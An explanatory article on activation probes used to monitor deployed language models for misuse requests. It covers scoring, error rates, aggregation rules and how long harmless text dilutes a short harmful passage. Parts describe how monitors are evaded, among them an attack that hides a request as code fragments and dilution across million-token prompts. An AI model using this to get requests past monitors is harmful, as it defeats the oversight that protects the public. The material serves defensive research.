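# Activation probes for detecting misuse of deployed language models: missed cases and score aggregation over long contexts

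## What an activation probe is and how its errors are counted

An activation probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the internal numbers a language model produces while it processes text. Companies that run language models use probes to screen their traffic for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The system flags a request if its score is above a set limit.

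Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge that training too weak to rely on, so providers must also monitor requests as they arrive. The obvious monitor is a second language model that processes everything the first one does. If the second model is about as capable as the first, it can double the cost of the service. A smaller model is cheaper but still expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that filtering the traffic of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds roughly 25% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of that money is spent on processing harmless text, because harmful requests make up a negligible share of real traffic. A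 probe avoids most of the expense by reusing computation the main model has already done.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation depends on the earlier tokens as well as the current one, so the activation for "port" can differ between a question about shipping and one about scanning a network. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use activations of 5,120 numbers from Beam, a model built by their company, Reflection AI.

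The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w · x + b

The result s is the token score, and a positive score means "looks harmful". To read the score as a probability, developers apply the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 3 becomes about 0.95 and a score of −3 becomes about 0.05. The system then compares this probability with a threshold. Since the sigmoid preserves order, comparing s with a matching threshold gives the same verdicts.

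Training a probe means finding w and b. Developers collect prompts labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, run them through the language model and record the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows steeply as the probe's score approaches the wrong label. A harmful prompt that the probe scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it scores at 0.1 adds about 2.3. The language model stays frozen, so a provider can retrain or replace the probe without changing the model's answers. The data sets can be small. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts, with activations from a single layer halfway through the model, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts for their detector of bioweapons requests.

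Activation probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks without letting the classifiers influence the networks. They compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. By 2025 researchers were using probes as safety monitors, and Google and Anthropic have since built them into their production safeguards.

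The early image experiments also help explain why such a simple classifier can work. Alain and Bengio found that a probe on the raw input of ResNet-50 misclassified 99% of validation images, while a probe on the last block misclassified 31%. The layers in between had rearranged the information in the image into a form that a weighted sum could use, without adding any. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) argues that a language model's activation is a fixed function of the input text, so an ideal reader with unlimited resources could do at least as well from the text alone. By this argument, a probe's good results are not evidence that it has access to a user's hidden intent. The probe's practical advantage is that it needs little extra computation.

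### What a score costs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, work out that computation for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They give the model L = 46 layers and activations of d = 4,096 entries. The probe needs one weight for each entry at each layer, and each weight costs one multiplication and one addition per token:

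2Ld = 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A separate classifier with N = 4 billion parameters needs about 2N, or 8 billion, operations for the same token. The probe therefore needs about 21,000 times fewer operations, and the gap grows with classifier size. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors. Both estimates leave out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair as long as the provider is already running the model to answer the user.

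Operation counts leave out the overhead of moving data around a busy server. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead with a somewhat more elaborate probe of about 350,000 parameters. When the probe shared the four graphics processors (GPUs) that served the model, output fell by 4.8% at 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system held back each token until its score had arrived. Running the probe on a separate fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%. Gao measured only the step of copying one layer's activations out of a 7-billion-parameter model, and found no measurable delay for single requests and a delay of 0.067% for batches of eight.

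### Misses, false alarms and rare harm

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that the classifier fails to flag, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. When misuse is rare, the FPR's denominator is far larger than the FNR's.

If a service receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are harmful, the base rate, or harmful share of all traffic, is one in 100,000. With an FPR of 0.1%, the classifier raises about 10,000 false alarms. With an FNR of 3%, it misses 3 of the harmful requests and catches 97, so just under 1% of its about 10,100 flags are correct. With an FNR of 88%, it misses 88 and catches 12, so only about one flag in 830 is correct.

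| FPR | False alarms | Correct share of flags at 3% FNR | Correct share of flags at 88% FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.96% | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.8% | 1.2% |

The good probe raises 10,097 flags and the bad one raises 10,012, so an operator who watched only the number of flags could not tell the probes apart. Missed requests do not appear in the log of flags, so measuring them requires a test set with known attacks.

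The two miss rates in the example come from Kramár and colleagues, who measured 3.03% and 87.88% for two probe designs on cyberattack requests they had placed in prompts approaching a million tokens. The false-alarm rate of 0.1% is an assumption. At the threshold Kramár and colleagues used, the design that missed 3% of the attacks also flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. If all 10 million requests in the example were of that kind, this would mean about 123,000 false alarms.

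False alarms burden legitimate users or the reviewers who sort them out, so developers set thresholds for a very low FPR. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with ChatGPT. An earlier system had refused 0.38% of production traffic, enough to limit its usefulness. Their finished system, which combines a probe with a larger classifier, flagged 0.05%. On 10 million requests, these rates would mean 38,000 refusals for the earlier system and 5,000 for the finished one.

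Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a miss counted 5 and a false alarm on a hard negative counted 2. A hard negative is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. The weights are a policy choice that can change both error rates considerably, so a miss rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Under these weights, one probe design missed 3.03% of long-prompt attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of harmless long prompts. In an earlier version, where a miss counted only 1, the same design missed 9.96% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 0.37% of the harmless prompts.

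A probe's FPR depends on the harmless traffic it is tested on as well as on its threshold. With the threshold fixed, that same design flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.71% of short hard negatives and 11.48% of multi-turn hard negatives. Alfano and colleagues saw a similar spread. A threshold that flagged 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

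### Why one summary number can mislead

To compare probes before choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of harmful cases caught, or 1 − FNR) against the FPR at each threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

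The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.1% uses only the first thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, which can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Suppose a probe scores 1% of harmless prompts above every harmful one and ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no harmful prompts at any FPR below 1%.

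Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant instructions in the data an AI agent retrieves. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. In a second test, on detecting high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text reached an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of positive cases at the 5% setting. It missed some of the others because the threshold was stricter than intended, flagging only 0.66% of harmless inputs.

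McKenzie and colleagues found the same gap in probes that detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Half of the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, so a far larger share of flags would be correct there than on live traffic in which such cases are rare.

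The figure of 43% is a "TPR at 1% FPR". The tester finds the threshold at which 1% of harmless cases trigger a flag, then reports the share of harmful cases that score above it. This directly measures what the operator wants to know, but it depends on very few examples. With 1,000 harmless test prompts, the ten highest scorers determine the threshold, so a handful of odd prompts can change the result. Cunningham and colleagues considered a single such point too noisy for comparing designs and used a log-space AUROC instead. They plotted the same curve with the FPR on a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 0.1 and took the area under it. The band from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the band from 1% to 10%, while on an ordinary axis it would take up only about an eleventh of the same range. If the area is scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, random guessing scores about 0.02, compared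 with 0.5 for an ordinary AUROC.

Alfano and colleagues use a partial AUROC, which keeps the ordinary FPR axis but cuts it off at 10% and rescales the area so that guessing still scores 0.5. Even this small change can alter which classifier ranks higher. On a set of single cybersecurity requests, their probe had the highest full AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948 for the language model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored higher on partial AUROC, 0.877 against 0.867, although that difference is within the margin of error. Scores from different studies are therefore directly comparable only if the studies report the same measure.

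None of them removes the need for enough harmless test data. Gao gives the minimum number n of independent harmless cases that a developer needs to certify any threshold at false-alarm rate α, with a chance δ of being wrong:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5% takes 59 test prompts with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kramár and colleagues had 812 harmless long prompts in their test set, so a probe that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of nearly 0.4%. Long prompts take a lot of compute to process, so the low false-positive rates that operators want are hardest to confirm for the longest prompts.

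### One label, many scores

The counting above assumes one score per request. A linear probe produces a score for every token, while the training label usually covers the whole prompt or exchange and records only whether it contains harm anywhere. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic illustrate the problem this causes using two exchanges that open with the same harmless words, after which only one turns harmful. If training compares every token's score with the label of its exchange, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to rate it as 50% likely to be harmful, even though it contains nothing harmful.

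The mismatch causes trouble again when the scores are combined to decide whether to flag a prompt. If any single high score can trigger a flag, each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Gao calculates this effect for repeated checks on an agent's task. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check flags 40% of harmless tasks after ten checks and 64% after twenty. If they are not, the rate after ten checks can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but a long prompt can contain up to a million tokens. Averaging all the scores prevents a single stray token from triggering a flag, but it misses short harmful passages in long prompts because they hardly change the average.

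## How token scores are combined into one verdict

An aggregation rule turns the token scores s₁ to sₙ of an n-token text into one score S, which the system compares with its threshold. The two simplest rules that use every token are averaging the scores and taking the highest one. Most of the others fall between these two.

Researchers who detect sounds in recordings faced the same problem earlier, because their training labels often show only that a siren or a bicycle occurs somewhere in a ten-second clip. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) assumes that a clip is positive if and only if at least one of its short frames is positive. For text, the same assumption would make a prompt harmful if and only if at least one of its tokens is harmful.

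Text only partly fits this assumption. An activation carries information from earlier tokens, so one token's score can reflect a whole harmful request. But attackers can also spread a request out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes an attack that hid a question in a codebase as word fragments, each returned by a different function, and told the model to reassemble it. No fragment is harmful alone, and the attack often becomes detectable only once the model starts putting them together in its answer. Choosing a rule therefore means guessing where the evidence of harm will appear.

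### The last token, the average and the maximum

The last-token rule ignores every score except the final one:

S = sₙ

Probing only the last token works if the language model has gathered the relevant information into that token's activation. The activation can draw on the whole text, but an ordinary prompt does not specifically lead the model to encode a judgement about harm there. When McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, the last-token probe did consistently poorly. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues prompted the judgement by appending a question asking whether the input contained harmful biological information, then probed the last token of that question. This "suffix probe" detected attacks about as well as their best other probe. However, the model has to process the extra question, which by their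 rough estimate requires about 3% of the model's own computation, compared with 0.1% for a probe without a suffix.

The mean rule gives every token the same say:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so developers can train on one averaged vector per prompt instead of thousands of separate ones. Averaging suits properties that run through a whole text. McKenzie and colleagues found it among their three best rules, and suggest this is because a conversation's stakes often depend on all of its tokens.

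The maximum rule follows the assumption from sound detection exactly:

S = maxₜ sₜ

One rule flags a text if any token scores high enough. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, this rule performed nearly as well as the best ones only on a set of doctor-patient conversations, where a few specific words may determine the label.

### Smoothing the scores before taking the maximum

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) requires a combining rule to give the same result regardless of the order of the items, as the mean and maximum do. For text, ignoring order discards useful information, because the tokens of a harmful passage are usually adjacent, while a stray high score is often isolated.

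The max-of-rolling-means rule uses that difference. It averages the scores in every window of T consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

S = maxₜ (sₜ + sₜ₊₁ + … + sₜ₊T₋₁) / T

McKenzie and colleagues set the window length T to 40 tokens, while *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses windows of 16. McKenzie and colleagues believe they were the first to use this rule in activation probes, though Kramár and colleagues note that text classifiers were taking maxima over local windows more than a decade ago. The rule works if a harmful passage fills most of at least one window.

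An exponential moving average (EMA) does a similar job without fixed windows. At each token, the system mixes the new score with the previous average, and at the end it keeps the highest value the average reached:

Eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) Eₜ₋₁, with E₀ = 0

S = maxₜ Eₜ

Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exponential moving average (EMA) probe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* because their mean probe did worse on long inputs. They set α, the weight on the newest token, to 0.5, which worked best in preliminary experiments. The weight halves with each earlier token, so a token ten places back has almost no effect on the average. They train an ordinary mean probe and apply the moving average only when they use the probe.

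This probe has two published versions. Cunningham and colleagues convert each token score to a probability with the sigmoid function before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores. A probability cannot exceed 1, so in the first version a single token can raise the average by at most 0.5, however extreme its score. In the second version, a single score of +20 against a background of −3 raises the average to +8.5.

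### Averages with unequal weights

Another way to keep harmless text from drowning out a harmful passage is to give some tokens more weight than others. Any weighted average has the form

S = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where aₜ is the weight of token t. If all the weights are equal, S is the mean.

In the softmax-weighted average, the weight depends on the token's own score:

aₜ = e^(sₜ/φ)

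The constant φ, called the temperature, sets how much extra weight high scores get. As φ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as φ grows, it approaches the mean. McKenzie and colleagues introduced this rule to activation probing too, with φ = 5. At that setting, a token that scores 8 points above another gets about five times its weight, compared with nearly 3,000 times at φ = 1.

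An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. It has a second vector q, of the same length as the activation, and computes

aₜ = e^(q · xₜ)

Training adjusts q and the scoring vector w together. The probe can therefore learn to give some tokens large weights whether they are evidence for harm or against it, which the softmax rule cannot do. McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. both credit the design to a 2025 paper by Kantamneni et al. Later versions use several such pairs of vectors, called heads, in parallel and add up their results. The rule makes no fixed assumption about where harmful text appears, but it relies on the learned weights for that text being large enough to outweigh all the remaining text.

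In the Gemini work, Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation xₜ through a small neural network with two layers of width 100, then compute the scores and weights from its output, yₜ. Their attention, MultiMax and rolling attention probes all include this network, so none of them is strictly linear, though each is still tiny next to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe works directly on the activations, so the "attention probes" in the two studies are somewhat different classifiers.

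### Rules designed for long prompts

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to replace the weighted average with a hard maximum. It has H heads, each with its own scoring vector vₕ. Each head finds its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

S = max over t of (v₁ · yₜ) + … + max over t of (v_H · yₜ)

With one head, MultiMax is the maximum rule applied to the network's output. With several heads, each head's maximum can come from a different token. One head might respond to the name of a target and another, thousands of tokens away, to a request for working attack code. The rule adds their scores whether or not the two passages are related.

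The rolling attention probe combines attention weights with windows. Within each window of 10 tokens it takes an attention-weighted average, and it keeps the highest window. For one head,

S = maxₜ (aₜ₋₉sₜ₋₉ + … + aₜsₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)

The sum in the denominator covers only the 10 tokens in the window, so the rest of the prompt cannot lower that window's score, though it may contain a window that scores higher. Unlike a plain window average, the rule can also detect a harmful phrase of two or three tokens if those tokens get most of the weight in their window.

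The last rule came out of an automated search. Kramár and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that perform best, a basic attention probe to start from. It tried about 2,500 designs. One of the early successes was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The best design at the end of the search takes minima as well as maxima:

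uₜ = (P yₜ) × softplus(G yₜ)

S = c · [maxₜ uₜ, −minₜ uₜ]

P and G are learned matrices, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), is always positive, so the second factor can strengthen or weaken a value but cannot change its sign. For each entry of u, the probe keeps the highest and lowest values anywhere in the prompt, and the learned weights c combine them. Strong evidence of harmlessness in one place can therefore affect the verdict alongside strong evidence of harm in another. The search rated its candidates partly on long prompts, which may be why it arrived at maxima on its own.

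### How long text dilutes a short harmful passage

A toy example shows how differently these rules behave as a prompt grows. Suppose that 200 consecutive tokens of a prompt are harmful and score +5 each, that every other token scores −3, and that the system flags anything above 0. All of these numbers are illustrations, not measurements. If p is the harmful tokens' share of the total weight, any weighted average comes to

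S = 5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3

The prompt is flagged only if p exceeds 3/8, or 37.5%.

Under the mean rule, p is the harmful share of the text. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, p is 2% and S is −2.84. In a prompt of 1,000,000 tokens, p is 0.02% and S is almost exactly −3. The mean probe misses the harmful passage in prompts longer than about 530 tokens.

For the attention probe, suppose each harmless token has a weight of 1 and each harmful token a weight of e⁶, or about 403. The 200 harmful tokens then have a combined weight of about 80,700. In the shorter prompt, they compete with 9,800 harmless tokens:

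p = 80,700 / (80,700 + 9,800) ≈ 0.89, so S ≈ +4.1

In the longer prompt, they compete with 999,800:

p = 80,700 / (80,700 + 999,800) ≈ 0.075, so S ≈ −2.4

As harmless tokens are added, the probe goes from confidently flagging the passage to confidently missing it, even though the scores and weights stay the same. The score crosses zero at about 134,000 harmless tokens, so a developer who tested the probe on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens would not see this failure.

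The table gives the results for the other rules, assuming the harmful passage is not at the end of the prompt. The last column is for a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens in which one stray token scores +5 and, if the rule uses attention, gets the weight e⁶.

| Rule | 200 harmful tokens in 10,000 | 200 harmful tokens in 1,000,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
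| Mean | −2.8 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 | −2.3 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Attention | +4.1 | −2.4 | −2.7 |
| Max of rolling means, 40 tokens | +5.0 | +5.0 | −2.8 |
| EMA, α = 0.5, raw scores | +5.0 | +5.0 | +1.0 |
| Rolling attention, 10 tokens | +5.0 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| Maximum, or MultiMax with one head | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

AlphaEvolve's max-and-min rule has no single entry because its result depends on the learned weights. Its inputs, the highest and lowest values, would be the same at both lengths, so dilution would not affect it either.

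An attention probe could escape dilution by giving harmful tokens still larger weights. If a harmful token's weight is e^m, the probe in this example flags the prompt only when e^m exceeds 0.3% of the number of harmless tokens. This requires m to be at least 3.4 for the shorter prompt and 8.0 for the longer one, and every tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a general result for the attention inside language models. If a fixed fraction of the other tokens have attention scores within a constant distance of the relevant token's score, the weight on the relevant token shrinks towards zero as the text grows. To prevent this, the gap between the relevant token's score and the others must grow with the logarithm of the length. Training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn such a gap, because a smaller one already separates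 the training examples.

Reading only the last token does not avoid the problem either, because the language model must itself use attention to carry information there. *LongGuard* (2026) measured this in six guardrail models, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. As the researchers added harmless text around an unsafe passage, the token from which the model makes its decision put less and less attention on the passage. When they instead filled the space by repeating the unsafe passage, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so the harmless text caused the drop, rather than length alone.

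The toy example exaggerates dilution by treating the tokens after the harmful passage as unaffected by it. In a real model, their activations can carry traces of the earlier request and score higher than −3. How much this reduces dilution has to be measured. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, as dilution would predict. This contradicts their statement that the probe "overtriggers" on long contexts.

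Dilution can also occur in very short texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that 53% of the tokens in their training examples on high-stakes requests were formatting markers, identical in harmful and harmless cases. Because these markers were weakening the signal, they excluded them before combining the remaining tokens.

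### How stray high scores add up

Rules that take a maximum have the opposite weakness: false alarms add up with length, as in Gao's calculation for repeated checks. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and that tokens are independent. The chance that a harmless prompt of n tokens triggers a flag is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

This is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens, a rate many operators would accept, but about 59% for 900,000 tokens. Keeping the rate at 0.1% for the longer prompts would require a chance per token of about one in 900 million.

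These numbers are again only illustrative, and real stray scores tend to cluster. If the same one-in-a-million tokens always came in runs of ten, there would be a tenth as many separate incidents, and the false-alarm rate at 900,000 tokens would be about 9% instead of 59%. That is still about 900 times the rate for a 1,000-token prompt with the same clustering.

One remedy would be to raise the threshold for longer prompts. If harmless token scores followed a normal distribution, reducing the chance that a harmless token scores above the threshold from one in a million to one in 900 million would mean raising the threshold from about 4.8 to 6.0 standard deviations above the average. This would lead to few additional missed attacks if harmful passages score well above both thresholds. If extreme scores are more common among harmless tokens than in a normal distribution, the threshold has to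 rise further and the probe will miss more attacks.

Averaging over a window reduces the effect of any single token's score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) averages over 16 tokens during training so that one spuriously high score does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In the toy example, a stray +5 among scores of −3 raises a 16-token average only to −2.5. If the noise in the token scores is independent, averaging M of them divides its variance by M. An exponential moving average (EMA) that gives the newest token weight α divides the variance by (2 − α)/α, which is 3 for α = 0.5. The EMA probe thus smooths independent noise only as much as a 3-token average does. It is more sensitive than that average to a single spike, because the newest token has half of the total weight instead of a third. In the table, the stray token raises the EMA to +1.0, which is enough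 for a false alarm.

A smaller α smooths the scores more but makes the EMA slower to detect short passages. With α = 0.1 on raw scores, an average that starts at −3 needs five tokens in a row at +5 to get above zero, compared with one token at α = 0.5. An α of about 0.12 would reduce variance as much as a 16-token average. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) sets α to 0.1 and applies the EMA to scores already averaged over 16 tokens.

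The rolling attention probe also uses windows, but they protect it mainly against dilution. It takes a weighted average within each window. A stray token with a high score dominates that average if it also gets a large weight, and the result is +4.8. If it gets the same weight as its neighbours, the result is −2.2. The probe's resistance to spikes therefore depends on whether it has learned in training to give misleading tokens little weight.

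Averaging scores over 10 or 40 tokens does not help when a harmless text looks suspicious for pages. He and colleagues argue that softmax and maximum rules respond to technical terms, and so raise false alarms when biologists or chemists discuss their ordinary work. In their tests, on exchanges averaging about 3,000 tokens, a rolling attention probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a log-space AUROC of 0.93 in telling jailbreak attempts from ordinary chats, but only 0.20 on a set where both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology. The softmax probe also relies on high-scoring tokens but scored 0.54 on the same biology set, so that reliance cannot fully explain the rolling probe's result. He and colleagues propose a training method that requires several windows to agree, but they acknowledge that it still struggles with long professional conversations full of specialist terms.

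### Updating the verdict one token at a time

A provider that screens a long prompt or a growing answer needs to update the verdict at each token without recomputing it from the beginning. This is easy for most of the rules. The mean requires only a running total and a count, the maximum requires only the highest score so far, and the EMA requires only its current and highest values. A rolling average also requires the last few scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues train with 16-token windows but switch to an EMA in use, because the EMA itself requires one stored number and the window would require a buffer of 16.

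An attention probe looks harder to update, since each new token changes the share of the weight that every earlier token has. Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough. Let Aₙ be the weighted average after n tokens, and Zₙ the sum of their weights. When the next token arrives, with score s and weight a, the system computes

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + a

β = a / Zₙ₊₁

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β (s − Aₙ)

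The average moves a fraction β of the way towards the new score, where β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. This gives exactly the same result as the full calculation. The activations can be discarded immediately, so memory use stays constant however long the text gets. The system stores the logarithm of Z because the exponentials can become too large to represent. The method works because the probe applies the same vector q to every token. It would not work for a probe with several stacked layers of attention.

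The update is an EMA whose α keeps changing, which shows dilution in another way. After 9,800 harmless tokens in the toy example, the first harmful token has β = 403/10,203, or about 4%, and 15 harmful tokens are enough to bring the average above zero. After 999,800 harmless tokens, β starts at 0.04% and raising the average above zero takes nearly 1,500 harmful tokens, so a 200-token passage is too short.

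If the harmful passage comes first, the running average is +5 after 200 tokens and stays positive for the next 134,000. A system that checks the average as the text comes in would catch this attack, but one that checks only the final average of a million-token prompt would miss it. Continuous checking does not help when the passage comes at the end. It can also cause false alarms early on, when the average covers only a few tokens and one unusual score can dominate it.

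The rolling attention probe can work similarly. It keeps the scores and weights for its 10-token window and the highest window result so far, so its memory use does not grow with prompt length either.

### Matching the rule to the training and the data

An aggregation rule can fail because the token scores were learned for a different rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers fitted a probe's direction on last tokens. Taking the maximum score over all tokens then gave a lower AUROC than reading only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10. The result shows that a direction learned at one position may give misleading scores elsewhere. The researchers did not test directions fitted on all tokens, so taking the maximum may not be a bad rule in general.

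Wang and colleagues analyzed how each rule affects training in sound detection. The maximum rule corrects only the highest-scoring frame of a recording, so the system can miss other occurrences of the same sound. The mean rule raises the score of every frame in a positive recording, including the silent ones. On one-second segments of their test recordings, the system trained with the maximum rule missed 3,154 of 4,360 sounds and produced 1,253 false detections, while the one trained with the mean rule missed 2,246 and produced 3,758. An EMA probe is trained with the mean but used with a maximum, so any harmless token whose score rose in training can trigger it.

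With attention, training can lower a negative recording's overall score by moving weight onto low-scoring frames, without correcting the high-scoring ones. The high scores do no harm while their weights stay small, but they count in full if a developer replaces the weighted average with a hard maximum. Kramár and colleagues tried this with a MultiMax probe trained with attention weights, and it raised far more false alarms than the attention probe, especially on long harmless prompts. Their result is consistent with this mechanism, although they do not propose it as the cause.

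Even with matched training, the best rule depends on the data. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), and none was best in every case. He et al. tested probes that separate requests about chemical weapons from harmless texts, and found that changing only the harmless test texts reversed the ranking of two rules. Against ordinary chats, the softmax probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a log-space AUROC of 0.84 and the mean probe 0.56. Against texts from ChemPile, a collection of chemistry material, the mean probe had 0.74 and the softmax probe 0.62.

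The choice of aggregation method can also seem to make little difference on short texts. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on public classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and recognising true statements, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. The 10-head MultiMax and rolling attention probes both had a median AUROC of 0.979. The attention probe scored slightly higher, at 0.983, although it is the only one of the three whose score long text can dilute.

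## Miss rates measured on very long prompts

The earlier example of 10 million requests used miss rates of 88% for the attention probe and 3% for the rolling attention probe, both on prompts of more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues measured these rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts about a million tokens at once. They wanted to know whether a probe can learn from short prompts, which take little compute to process, and still work on long ones. They trained each probe and set its threshold on short prompts, then applied it unchanged to the long ones.

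### Building the long prompts

The probes run only on the user's input, so the test measures how well they detect harmful requests, not harmful answers. The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts (all under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 conversations that build up to an attack over several turns.

To make a harmless long prompt, Kramár and colleagues took an ordinary coding request and asked Gemini to reproduce several related GitHub repositories from memory. They kept the repositories with permissive licences and added their code before or after the request until the prompt was nearly as long as the model allows. They built the long attacks in a similar way, using harmful requests that appear in none of the other data sets. In these prompts, they placed the request before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

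Both kinds of long prompt therefore contain the same kind of filler, and a probe cannot tell them apart by recognising the code.

The test included no prompts of intermediate length, so the results cannot show at what length a probe starts to fail. The harmless long prompts were all ordinary coding requests, with no hard negatives such as a request to audit a large security tool. The rolling attention probe flagged about ten times as many short hard negatives as ordinary short prompts, so its false-alarm rate on long security work could be much higher than in this test.

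### Choosing thresholds on short prompts

The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, so of the three error weights described earlier, the one for hard negatives had no effect on the thresholds. The quantity that each threshold minimised was

(50 × FPR + 5 × FNR) / 55

With these weights, one more percentage point of false alarms is acceptable only if it lowers the miss rate by more than ten points. No long prompt influenced this trade-off. The harmless prompts also changed in subject, from topics unrelated to coding in the validation set to only coding in the test set.

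Training also depends on a random starting point, or seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. The table shows test results for these probes and for three Gemini models that received the prompt as text with an instruction to classify it.

| Classifier | Short-prompt FNR | Long-prompt FNR | Long-prompt FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
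| Mean probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| EMA probe | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve's max-and-min probe | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

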